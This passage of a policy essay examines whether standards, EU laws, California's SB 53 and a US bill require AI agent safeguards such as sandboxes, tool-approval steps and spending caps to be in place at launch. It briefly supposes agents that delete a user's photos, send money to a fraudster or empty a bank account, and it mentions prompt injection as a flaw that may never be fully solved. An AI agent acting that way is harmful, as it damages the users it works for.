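Such documents list risks to protect against but seldom specify when to do so. A developer can address all ten of OWASP's risks after launch and still call its product aligned with the list. Standards gain force when customers, insurers or courts rely on them. A hospital could refuse to buy an agent that lacks a report on each of the ten risks, and an insurer could charge more to cover it. A court could also treat a well-known standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Researchers could check purchasing contracts for dated requirements,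 which would show whether customers had made a guardrail a condition of sale.

A shared standard can also spread a missing safeguard to the developers who adopt it. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next spring. The first version had no standard way for a remote tool to check who was connecting to it. A revision added one in March 2025. The protocol recommends that a person be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool, but it can't enforce this, so each developer that builds on it still has to decide whether to have the approval step ready at launch.

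### Laws that fix an order

Several laws do specify what has to come before a release, although what they require ranges from a working safeguard to a published document.

| Law | What it requires, and when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when a product goes on sale | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
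| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Human oversight, security and a conformity check before sale | Originally due in August 2026; amendments push the main duties back to December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
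| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and a report before or at each release of a new frontier model | In force since January 2026 |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal evaluation of advanced AI before deployment | Bill introduced in September 2025, not law |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring developers to release guardrails together with features. It covers software sold in the EU, including browsers and programs that run on the user's machine, so it should apply to products like Comet and Claude Code. Makers must assess the risks, ship the product in a secure configuration, and supply security updates after release.

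How strict this is for agents depends on two questions that regulators haven't yet had to settle: whether a sandbox that is off by default can ever count as a secure configuration, and whether prompt injection is a "known exploitable" flaw. OpenAI says prompt injection may never be fully solved, so a literal reading of that phrase could keep every browser agent off the market. Regulators will more likely accept some remaining risk if the maker limits the damage, which would favour environment limits and spending caps over classifiers.

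Under the act, a foundation that supports an open-source project without selling it has only light duties, such as having a security policy and reporting flaws that attackers are using. OpenClaw's default settings might therefore be exempt from the main rules, but a company that sold a product built on OpenClaw would have to meet them.

The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models led to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Companies that follow the code set risk levels in advance, write a safety report before putting a model on the market and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. This process closely resembles the scaling policy of 2023, but a regulator now reads the reports.

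The rules for high-risk systems more directly require safeguards before release, but they apply only to certain uses, such as hiring, credit and education. An agent that screens job applicants would need human oversight and a conformity check before sale, while one that books travel would probably need neither.

Liability rules, by contrast, let developers release when they like but make them pay for some of the harm. Under the new EU directive, an injured person can claim compensation for defective software without proving that the maker was careless. A maker can also be liable for failing to supply a security update. But a later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so developers needn't hold back a guardrail for fear of admitting a defect.

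The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data files, but not purely financial loss. A user may have a claim if the travel agent deletes their family photos, but has to rely on other laws if it books the wrong hotel, cancels a flight or sends money to a fraudster. In the earlier worked example, waiting became more profitable only when the seller bore more than 40% of the harm. Most of that harm was financial, so this directive would do little to raise the seller's share.

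California's SB 53 is the law that most directly turns voluntary commitments into duties. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The law sets the deadline for this report but lets the developer choose the safeguards. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so it could avoid a fine for breaking a promise to pause by deleting the promise first.

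In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would go much further. It would forbid developers to deploy advanced AI systems without taking part in a federal testing programme. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In his essay, Amodei proposes a federal law with some of the same elements. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland supports the testing and the power to block, but would prefer limits on the computing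 power that companies spend on AI research. According to Mowshowitz, the three existing bills that Amodei endorses concern computer chips and export controls.

Amodei's five principles also concern models, but his proposal would reach agent features through the state powers and legal liability he wants Congress to preserve. States could still pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complies with the federal law could still be liable for failing to take reasonable care. A customer whose agent emptied a bank account could then argue in court that a careful developer would have had a spending cap ready at launch.
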